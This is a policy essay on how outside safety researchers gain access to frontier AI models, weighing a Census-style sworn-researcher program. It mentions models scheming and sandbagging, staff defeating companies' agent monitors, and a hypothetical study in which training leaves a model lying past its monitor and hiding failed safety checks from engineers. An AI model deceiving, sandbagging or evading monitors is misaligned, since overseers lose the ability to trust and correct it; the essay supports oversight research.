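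About a quarter of the network's projects are in other fields, such as demography, sociology and public health, and the two researchers had no data on what those projects produced. It is also unclear how the network affects which questions researchers study. Nagaraj and colleagues warn that good administrative records may draw economists toward questions the records can answer and away from collecting their own data. A count of papers and citations would include the added research using these records as a gain but would miss the surveys that economists never ran.

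## How outside safety researchers get access to AI models now

Private companies own most frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. No single law provides for outside researchers' access to these models the way Title 13 does for factory records. A researcher who wants to know whether a model would deceive its users can open an account like any other customer. For more access than that, she almost always needs the company's consent, and the terms vary by company and project.

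### What safety researchers want to see

| What companies hold back | What it lets a researcher test | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves | What happens inside the model when it lies, and how easily retraining removes its safeguards | Let anyone with enough computers run the model, without safeguards |
| Hidden reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model plans to deceive, or suspects a test | Help competitors train their own models to imitate it |
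| Unreleased models and versions saved during training | When a bad behavior first appeared, and what could go wrong before release | Expose a company's plans, or a model with unfinished safeguards |
| "Helpful-only" versions, which answer even harmful requests | The most help the model could give someone building a weapon | Give criminals that help |
| Training details | Whether training rewarded the bad behavior | Help competitors catch up |
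| Incident records | How often models misbehave in real use, and how the company responds | Show attackers what works, or expose customers' data |

A leak of weights would do the most lasting harm, because a company can cancel a stolen password or fix a flaw that an incident record reveals, but it cannot recall weights that someone has copied. But a researcher can study weights without holding a copy if the company runs her analysis on its own computers, much as the Census Bureau keeps its files in Bowie.

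OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors who read models' hidden reasoning identified cases of scheming or "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). The models' answers alone might not have revealed these cases.

Researchers also want to start testing earlier, because outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. A company may use a model internally long before selling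 it, and testing the final version cannot undo any harm done before then.

Some risks come from a company's procedures rather than its model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had an employee spend three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Questioning a finished model would not have exposed these.

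Incident records are the hardest of these for outsiders to get. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The scheme is voluntary, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the six reports are.

### Levels of access

Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager asked researchers in 2023 what access their work required, and recommended that companies build interfaces for research. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems. An auditor who has a model's weights can mount stronger attacks on its safeguards and look inside the model for the causes of its behavior.

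Later work uses a similar scale. Black-box access means sending questions and reading answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access covers all of those workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts documents, source code, training data and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, a term Casper and colleagues had also used.

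The categories of access are not yet standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts the ability to retrain a model on custom data as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as outside-the-box. An evaluator negotiating for "grey-box access" should therefore ask the company to list what the term includes.

In January 2026, when both papers appeared, few outsiders had more than black-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they rarely got even black-box access more than a few weeks before a model's launch, and the developer decided whether to grant it.

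### The arrangements of late 2026

| Arrangement | Who chooses the researcher | What binds her | Who can stop publication | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account or company researcher program | Anyone can open an account; the company picks program members | Terms of service | Usually nobody in advance | Closed account, possible lawsuit |
| Contract with a private evaluator | The company | Non-disclosure agreement | The company, under OpenAI's published terms | Loss of access, possible lawsuit |
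| Evaluators working inside a company | The company, which picks the organization | Contract and site rules | The company can redact evidence | Loss of access, possible lawsuit |
| US and UK government institutes | The government, with the company's consent | Agreement with the company; officials' duty of secrecy | The government; the company's say depends on the agreement | Dismissal, possible prosecution |
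| US framework under the June 2026 order | The government | Terms not public | Not public | Not public |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission | The AI Act's confidentiality rules | The Commission | Discipline or legal action |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably a contract | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

### Ordinary accounts and the safe harbor proposals

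Terms of service generally forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, but a safety researcher often has to try to do so. If she asks a model how to make a nerve agent, to see whether it refuses, she looks like someone who wants to make one. The company may close her account, and she may fear a lawsuit under laws against unauthorized computer use.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes legal and technical safe harbors for researchers who test AI systems, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (red teaming). A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of their accounts. Under the legal version, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical version, it would protect their accounts from suspension, for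 example by letting universities vouch for them or by offering an independent appeal.

Company researcher programs do less than this. The company chooses which applicants to accept, and its free credits normally pay for the same models the public uses. Longpre and colleagues called such subsidies a useful first step but wanted protection that depended less on the companies.

Companies have since done more to reward people who report flaws. OpenAI pays for reports of security flaws and invites research by hackers "acting in good faith". In 2026 it added a public channel for reporting safety problems, such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an AI agent, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It asks people who report vulnerabilities not to publicize the details while it works on a fix. A bounty does little for a researcher whose account the company closes halfway through her tests,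 because it mainly helps people who have already found something.

### Contracts with private evaluators

Evaluators who test models before release sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. It offers to pay every evaluator, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Under one contract, the evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit the reasons OpenAI can refuse approval.

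That contract also treats the answers of an unreleased model, including individual versions of it, as confidential. If an evaluator finds that an early version lies to users and OpenAI corrects this before launch, the evaluator may still need permission to describe the version that lied, because it was never released. Another, less strict excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows academic papers on versions that the public can use. A sworn census researcher, by contrast, must keep the records secret for life.

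METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies. It sent them the draft a week early to notify them, not to get their approval. However, each company could remove non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason, which gave them all some leverage.

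If an evaluator leaks confidential information, the company can end the evaluator's access and sue for breach of contract. Federal law also punishes theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that this would hurt the owner. Carelessly exposing a password would not meet that standard.

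Much therefore depends on how evaluators supervise their own staff. METR checks applicants' backgrounds and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating a model can see its answers. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have. For much the same reason, the Census Bureau forbids researchers to reveal who is missing from a dataset.

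Attackers have also targeted evaluators. In March 2026 one group stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May another group probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Since then some evaluators have begun working on the companies' premises, which reduces the amount of sensitive material on outside systems.

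### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic began with METR in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

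METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results appeared in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

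In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not block this awkward conclusion, which counts in the arrangement's favor. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. Another economist can apply for the same census records and repeat a study, whereas another evaluator could check METR's work only if Anthropic agreed.

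OpenAI announced a narrower program on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
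- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults over six weeks.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce has published the most detail about its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning and will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will receive the unredacted findings.

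Apollo Research also may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also gives the company some control over what a worried engineer can tell the public through Apollo.

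These terms fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on its approved list and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

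Two months earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and to be able to talk to staff privately. They would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' information, and only through a time-limited process. They also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Some signatories work for evaluators, so they were partly acting in their own interest. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own principles, published four days later, include time for a company to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

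The companies can also end these arrangements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, and that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees. METR had disclosed the ties itself. METR says it runs on donations but gets access and computing credits from AI companies. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could send METR's staff home, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

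### Government testers and new laws

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI was among the first to sign, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US center is part of the Commerce Department, like the Census Bureau. Its employees face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs under the Trade Secrets Act if they disclose a company's business secrets without legal authority. British testers are civil servants with their own duties of confidentiality, and the Official Secrets Act covers some information, such as defense secrets.

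In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether private researchers have any role in it.

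The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. An outside expert could therefore examine a model over the company's objections, but only to answer the Commission's questions. Everyone involved must follow the act's confidentiality rules. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may struggle to reach the unreleased models that worry Apollo Research.

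Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the audits work like financial ones, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. A developer could then replace an auditor it disliked, but it would still have to be audited, whereas Anthropic could simply stop working with METR.

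*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a related bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House on July 23, 2026 and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name. Neither the Commission's powers nor the Illinois audits give academics a way to apply for access to study their own questions, so they must still persuade a company to let them in.

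## Would sworn status work for AI safety researchers?

An economist who wants factory records applies to a public agency under published rules, but a safety researcher who wants to study a company's unreleased model has to persuade the company to allow it. One remedy would be to give safety researchers the same arrangement as economists, including the oath. No published proposal appears to do this for frontier AI models, so anyone making the case has to combine proposals that each cover part of it.

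### Proposals that come close

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers keep their AI systems on their own computers and let people use them through the cloud. The Census Bureau's terminals work in much the same way, because the researcher sends instructions and the files stay where they are. Under Shevlane's plan, however, the developer decides who gets access.

*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) recommends research data centers as a "proven model" for opening social media companies' data to researchers. It suggests a European enclave where researchers would run programs on the data and take out only reviewed results. The plan covers posts and recommendation systems, not frontier models. It adopts the Bureau's use of secure computers and output review, but not its oath.

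*Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let only credentialed researchers download models that are risky but useful to science. Its precedents are dbGaP, a US repository of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health records. Researchers would go through vetting like the Bureau's but would then have their own copies, outside any laboratory. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) would instead keep hazardous biological data for training AI in locked-down computing environments, following the Five Safes framework (safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs). The Bureau's background checks, proposal review, removal of names, laboratories and disclosure review match these almost exactly.

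The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending before a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would make large developers hire outside auditors. A developer could confine the auditors to its premises and restrict their note-taking, as the Bureau does with economists (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026, text from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes licensed verifiers for the very largest developers, but the criminal penalties it describes are for willfully violating the government's emergency orders.

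### The argument and its premises

Put together, these proposals suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Some safety research needs access that would be too dangerous to give everyone.
2. Contracts leave each company free to choose its own critics.
3. A public oath backed by criminal law makes vetted outsiders trustworthy enough to have that access.
4. A public body can vet the researchers, run the laboratory and review the results fairly.

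If all four premises are true, Congress should let a public body swear in safety researchers as the Census Bureau swears in economists. The Bureau's experience helps mainly in judging the premises about the oath and the laboratory. The others depend on facts about AI companies and on which public body would do the work.

### How much research needs dangerous access

Researchers can study many safety questions without special access, such as how deception arises in a model that anyone can download. For other questions, software can protect both the researcher's and the company's confidential information. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each kept their secrets from the other.

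These methods are not enough for studying the inner workings of one company's model. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that research on a model's internal mechanisms often requires its weights, and that tracing when a fault first appeared requires versions saved during training.

Releasing the weights publicly would be a poor solution. Meta's license prohibited military use of its downloadable models, but military developers allegedly used them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. The first premise therefore holds, but only for a minority of safety research, so a sworn program could be small.

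### Putting the company in the factory's place

The second premise is largely true today. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate." Such access could lead companies to select projects in a biased way, and there is some evidence of this in social media. According to *The Accountability Paradox*, the projects that TikTok approved for its research program mostly studied users' behavior or the platform's positive effects, though this could also reflect who applied.

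Copying the Census Bureau would not solve the problem by itself, because the Bureau also chooses its researchers. It has no duty to appoint anyone and may reject projects on sensitive topics. An economist who wanted to expose the Bureau's failings would need the Bureau's permission to use its records. The arrangement works reasonably well because economists mostly study others, such as factory owners, who have no say in which economists read their census forms.

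To apply the precedent to AI, Congress would have to treat AI companies like the factories whose records the Census Bureau holds, and give the Bureau's role to a public body. This would also answer the objection that a benefit requirement would make critics serve the company. Sworn economists' work must benefit the Bureau, not the factories, so sworn safety researchers would have to help the public body understand the risks of AI.

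The public body's priorities could still distort research. An agency concerned mainly with national security might welcome a study of biological weapons but see little benefit in one about chatbots that manipulate lonely customers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, in Tech Policy Press, argues for research capacity outside the industry that also covers concerns such as privacy and the integrity of information. The law could reduce the problem by listing the kinds of risk that count.

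### Who owns the model

A bigger difference is that the Bureau already holds the records that economists study, while companies own their models. But the factory records were once in private hands too. Title 13 requires businesses to answer the economic census, and section 224 lets courts fine those that refuse. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* page, other agencies also make their data available through the research data centers and help govern the program. Even a commercial data owner can sign an agreement that lets one project load its files. The organization providing access therefore doesn't need to own the data, but the owner must either consent or be legally required to share it.

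A quicker route would be for a few companies to agree to admit anyone the public body had sworn in. But a company could still shut out a critic by withdrawing its consent, which is the problem sworn status is meant to solve.

A legal duty to provide access would need an act of Congress, or at least a clearer legal basis than exists now. According to Lawfare, it is hard to assess whether the president could require companies to submit models for vetting. Some bills would compel access, but not for researchers with their own questions. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The law firm considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form this session. The FRONTIER Act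 would give auditors access to records, staff and systems, but the developer would hire the auditors.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. A duty to admit researchers could also apply to the whole company. It would then cover models that the company uses internally and never releases, which a duty triggered by a product launch would miss.

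Companies might argue that compelled access takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it promised to keep. It found no taking where a company had submitted its data knowing that the agency might disclose them. A law that kept weights secret and announced its terms in advance would have a fairly strong defense. Companies would probably still sue, because a frontier model is worth far more than the pesticide data in that case.

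### What a prison term can protect

The third premise depends partly on the price a thief could get. Suppose a buyer offers G dollars for a secret, the researcher would pay V dollars to avoid prison, and the chance of conviction is p. Selling has a negative expected value when

p × V > (1 − p) × G, which means p > G / (G + V)

If V is $5 million and the secret is a factory's sales figures, worth $400,000 to an investor, an 8% chance of conviction is enough to make the sale not worth the risk. If the secret is a set of model weights and a foreign government offers $50 million, the chance must be above 91% to deter the sale. These amounts are invented, but they show why a five-year sentence could deter one crime and not the other. A fine of twice the profit would help only if the researcher could pay it.

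For protecting model weights, the secure laboratory matters more than the penalty for disclosure. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes "weight enclaves", isolated computer systems in a single building where staff can run, retrain and analyze a model. The enclaves run only authorized software, and a limit on outgoing data makes it hard to copy the weights over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so copying it at 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years.

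An economist can easily remember one company's sales, but nobody can memorize a model's trillion weights, so in this respect a secure laboratory suits AI models better than census records. But some of a developer's secrets are short. A researcher could remember a training method that fits in two sentences, and only her honesty and the threat of punishment would stop her from passing it on. A sworn program should therefore give researchers more access to weights than to training details.

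State-backed thieves pose a different problem, because a foreign intelligence service might bribe, threaten or hack a researcher, and its officers would be beyond the reach of American courts. The Institute for Progress argues that AI developers are underinvesting in defenses against such attackers because they are racing one another. Sworn researchers would add to this risk, but perhaps not by much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, notes that many people get access to a model's weights while building it, and recommends limiting access to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. Thirty outsiders supervised in an enclave would be a small addition to a workforce with broader access.

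The oath would also fill a gap in trade secret law, which covers only thieves who intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An offense modeled on section 214 would apply to a researcher who knowingly posted a model's hidden reasoning just to impress her colleagues.

The Bureau's clean record is weaker evidence for the oath than it seems, because sworn economists have little reason to leak. A safety researcher who believes that a model could kill people has a much stronger reason, and the IRS contractor Charles Littlejohn went to prison for a leak he said he made out of conviction. The third premise is therefore plausible for model weights in an enclave but doubtful for a finding that a researcher thinks the public urgently needs. Better whistleblowing rules would reduce the risk of such a leak more than longer prison sentences would.

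### A public body to run the program

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious candidate. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But Congress has not formally established its legal status, and CAISI's first choice of director, a former Anthropic researcher, left abruptly, PYMNTS reported. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements for access, and the Tech Policy Press article argues that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence.

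Its parent, the Commerce Department, has conflicting roles. The department promotes American AI abroad, and in June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market. Researchers and companies might reasonably fear that research findings would be used in a dispute between the department and a company.

Other hosts are still only proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center, a private organization that works long-term for one agency. That structure could give the host some independence, but the proposed laboratory would also support export promotion. The CREATE AI Act would set up a national research resource that offers structured access to AI models, but FedScoop reported that lawmakers had not managed to pass it.

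The host would need a firm basis in law, because an agency's leaders can abolish what they have created. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the FRONTIER Act from the Canary Institute, gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks but was not established by statute. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. The critique also notes that the FRONTIER Act's chief overseer would have no fixed term, Senate confirmation or appropriated funds. The Institute for Progress recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, a rough indication of what serious testing costs.

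A statute is not a complete safeguard, since the Census Bureau has one and a political appointee still became co-chair of its confidentiality committee. The fourth premise is the weakest. A fair public host is possible, but none exists yet, and the Bureau's recent disputes show that even a well-established host can come under pressure.

The public body could leave each model in its developer's enclave and control who enters and what leaves. This would be safer than storing every company's weights in one federal facility. In the 1960s, economists proposed a National Data Center to hold federal records in one place, and Congress rejected it after a fierce fight over privacy, as Sarathy recounts. A central store of model weights would be an even more attractive target. If the models stayed with their developers, each company would supply the model by which outsiders judge it, so the public body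 would have to check that researchers see the version the company actually uses. It could compare digital fingerprints of the files.

Fair vetting is also hard when a field has few standard credentials. *Beyond Release* warns that choosing people from priority areas of expertise may exclude useful contributions that nobody foresaw. The research data centers have had a similar problem, and a project described by America's DataHub (2023) aimed to find ways of reaching users beyond the traditional base at the most research-intensive universities. Some safety researchers work at small nonprofits or on their own, so requiring every applicant to have a university post would exclude them.

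### Rules that would suppress or delay findings

Some of the Bureau's rules would defeat the purpose of safety research if Congress copied them unchanged. The most harmful is disclosure review designed to hide identities. The Bureau requires at least three firms behind an estimate, so a study of one company's model would fail. Averaging across companies would not help much, because there are so few. If three developers' models deceive users 10% of the time on average, a developer whose own rate is 4% can work out that the other two average 13%, but users still can't tell which model to avoid.

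There is a reasonable case for anonymity. The Bureau promises it partly because people answer more honestly when they feel safe, and companies that expect bad publicity may hide their problems. But a developer legally required to open its systems has less room to hide problems than a business filling in a form. Congress could also reward candor by reducing penalties for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, as in the rules *Frontier AI Auditing* describes.

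Reviewers of AI research should withhold dangerous details, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, and trade secrets that aren't needed to support the finding, but not a company's name. The FRONTIER Act usefully requires developers that redact published reports to describe the kind of material they removed, justify the removal and send the government an unredacted copy. A program for sworn researchers should go further and let the public body, not the company, decide what to remove.

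Delay would do almost as much damage. The Bureau estimates that project approval, sworn status and the review of results take about 31 to 35 weeks in total, not counting the research. Companies often replace their leading models in less time. The Bureau's six-week review of results alone would take twice as long as the 21 days that the Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency.

The public body could avoid most of this delay by vetting and swearing in a pool of researchers before they have projects, since background checks do not depend on the research question. It could also approve a standard set of tests once and apply it to each new model. Some research can wait, such as a study of how deception develops during training, which may remain useful after the company retires the model, provided the company keeps the saved versions.

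A lifetime duty of secrecy needs an exception for reporting danger. Suppose a sworn researcher learns that a company has concealed evidence that its model helps people make pathogens. Under a law copied from section 214, she could go to prison for telling a congressional committee. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for creating a confidential channel for reports without protecting the employees who use it. The bill's rule for licensed verifiers is a better starting point, because it requires them to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Sworn researchers need a similar duty, and protection when they go to Congress or an inspector general.

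The secrecy could also expire. The National Archives releases individual answers from the population census after 72 years, and an AI company's secrets lose their value much sooner. One of OpenAI's contracts with evaluators already ends most secrecy duties after two years.

The Bureau's residence rule would exclude many capable people, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The public body could accept vetting by trusted allied governments. Export law might still be an obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even inside the United States.

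### Examiners, clearances and vetted platform researchers

Several existing arrangements are closer to the AI problem than the Census Bureau's in at least one respect.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the person | Whose questions | Can the company refuse? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | The regulator | The regulator's | No | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
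| Holder of a security clearance | A government agency | The agency's | Depends on the contract or law | Usually only what the government clears |
| Vetted researcher under the EU's Digital Services Act | A national regulator | The researcher's, about risks to society | It can ask for changes, but the regulator decides | The results, free of charge |
| Sworn AI researcher, as reconstructed here | A public body | The researcher's, about the risks of AI | Only on limited grounds | Results that name the company, with justified redactions |

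Federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs without its consent, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. They can be prosecuted for some disclosures of what they learn. But they work for the regulator and investigate its questions, so a professor cannot become an examiner to do her own study. The public also sees almost nothing of their reports. Bank examination is therefore a good model for routine supervision but a poor one for independent research.

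Security clearances solve the problem of vetting but little else. They are mostly limited to US citizens, and they govern information that the government owns or controls, which normally doesn't include a private company's model. If the government did classify a model, a researcher might never be able to publish what she found.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms in the EU, is the closest match. A researcher who belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data may ask a national regulator for access. If the regulator agrees, the platform must provide the data. The platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The researcher must promise to publish her results free of charge. To apply this model to AI,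 Congress would mostly need to add the oath, the laboratory and the criminal penalty.

Early experience with researcher access under the act shows how a company can obey part of the law and resist the rest. *The Accountability Paradox* scored X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta against eight of Article 40's requirements. All four complied on secure access, and none complied on historical data. At one platform, about 34% of the applications whose outcomes were public in 2023 and 2024 succeeded, though the sample was incomplete and not random. The scores are the paper's own judgments, and the detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only in October 2025. Even so, the scores suggest that building the laboratory is easier than making a reluctant company put everything relevant inside it.

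A similar right of access to AI models would probably turn out the same way without a regulator that imposes fines. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### One study from application to publication

Suppose Congress has created such a program, and a computer scientist at a state university wants to test the claim in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* that training a model against the misbehavior its developer detects mostly makes the misbehavior harder to notice. The table lists the Census rules and how each would work in her study.

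| Census rule | Rule in this study | Kept, changed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Oath with criminal penalties | The same, but the oath also covers misuse | Kept and widened |
| Use only of the files named in the proposal | Use only of the model versions named | Kept |
| No internet or USB drives, and full activity logs | The same, with phones banned | Kept and tightened |
| Project must benefit the Bureau | Project must improve public understanding of AI risks | Changed |
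| Vetting after project approval | Vetting before it | Changed |
| Three of the past five years in the US | Vetting by the US or an allied government | Changed |
| Review hides who is in the data | Review removes dangerous details and unneeded trade secrets | Changed |
| Extra review of more than 5,000 estimates | Extra review of large amounts of raw model output | Changed |
| Secrecy for life | Secrecy for ten years, with an exception for reporting danger | Changed |
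| At least three firms behind each estimate | None | Dropped |
| No specific policy recommendations, and possible refusal of sensitive topics | None | Dropped |
| Remote access from an approved room | None | Dropped |

She asks for eight versions of one company's model, saved before, during and after the training that penalized deception. She also asks for the model's hidden reasoning and the records of the company's monitor, a system that flags suspicious answers. She explains in her application that downloadable models cannot answer her question because they have not gone through this company's training or monitoring. The company has 15 days to object. It points out that the monitor's records contain customers' conversations, so the public body has the company run the monitor on her tests instead.

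The public body approves the project in three weeks. The researcher and her doctoral student took the oath a year earlier, and the British government has vetted their co-author in London. She has sold her shares in AI companies, because the program has adopted the FRONTIER Act's rule that an auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

The team writes 2,000 test scenarios. In one, the model must fix a program to pass every check, including one that is impossible to pass, and then report what it did. The researchers know the truth in each case, so they can count the lies without relying on the company's monitor. They keep the scenarios from the company so that it can't train the model to pass them. Their analysis programs have to wait for a security review because the enclave runs only authorized software.

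Suppose they get these results:

| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the model lies | 12% | 8% |
| Scenarios in which the monitor catches a lie | 10% | 1% |
| Share of lies that the monitor misses | 1 in 6 | 7 in 8 |

The company sees only what its monitor catches, so it would think deception had fallen by 90%. Deception actually fell by a third, from 12% to 8%. With 2,000 scenarios, the margin of error on that drop is about two percentage points, so the improvement is real. The claim is partly right, because training made the model more honest, but it also made the remaining lies much harder to catch.

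In the ninth week, the student notices that the version on public sale sometimes hides failed safety checks from the engineers using it. The researchers tell the public body within 72 hours, and it warns the company. If the law had required an imminent catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does, the finding might not have qualified for a confidential report, and the duty of secrecy would have kept the researchers from warning anyone outside the program. The threshold for a confidential report should therefore be lower than the threshold for an emergency order.

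After 12 weeks of work they submit their tables, programs and 40 transcripts of the model's reasoning for review. The reviewer immediately approves publishing the company's name and the rates of lying. The company objects to releasing the transcripts because competitors could train on them, and the reviewer allows five short extracts. The company also objects to publishing how often its monitor misses lies, since attackers would learn that the monitor is weak. This decision is harder because that number is also the main finding. The reviewer withholds the number for 30 days so that the company can improve the monitor, then allows the researchers to publish it.

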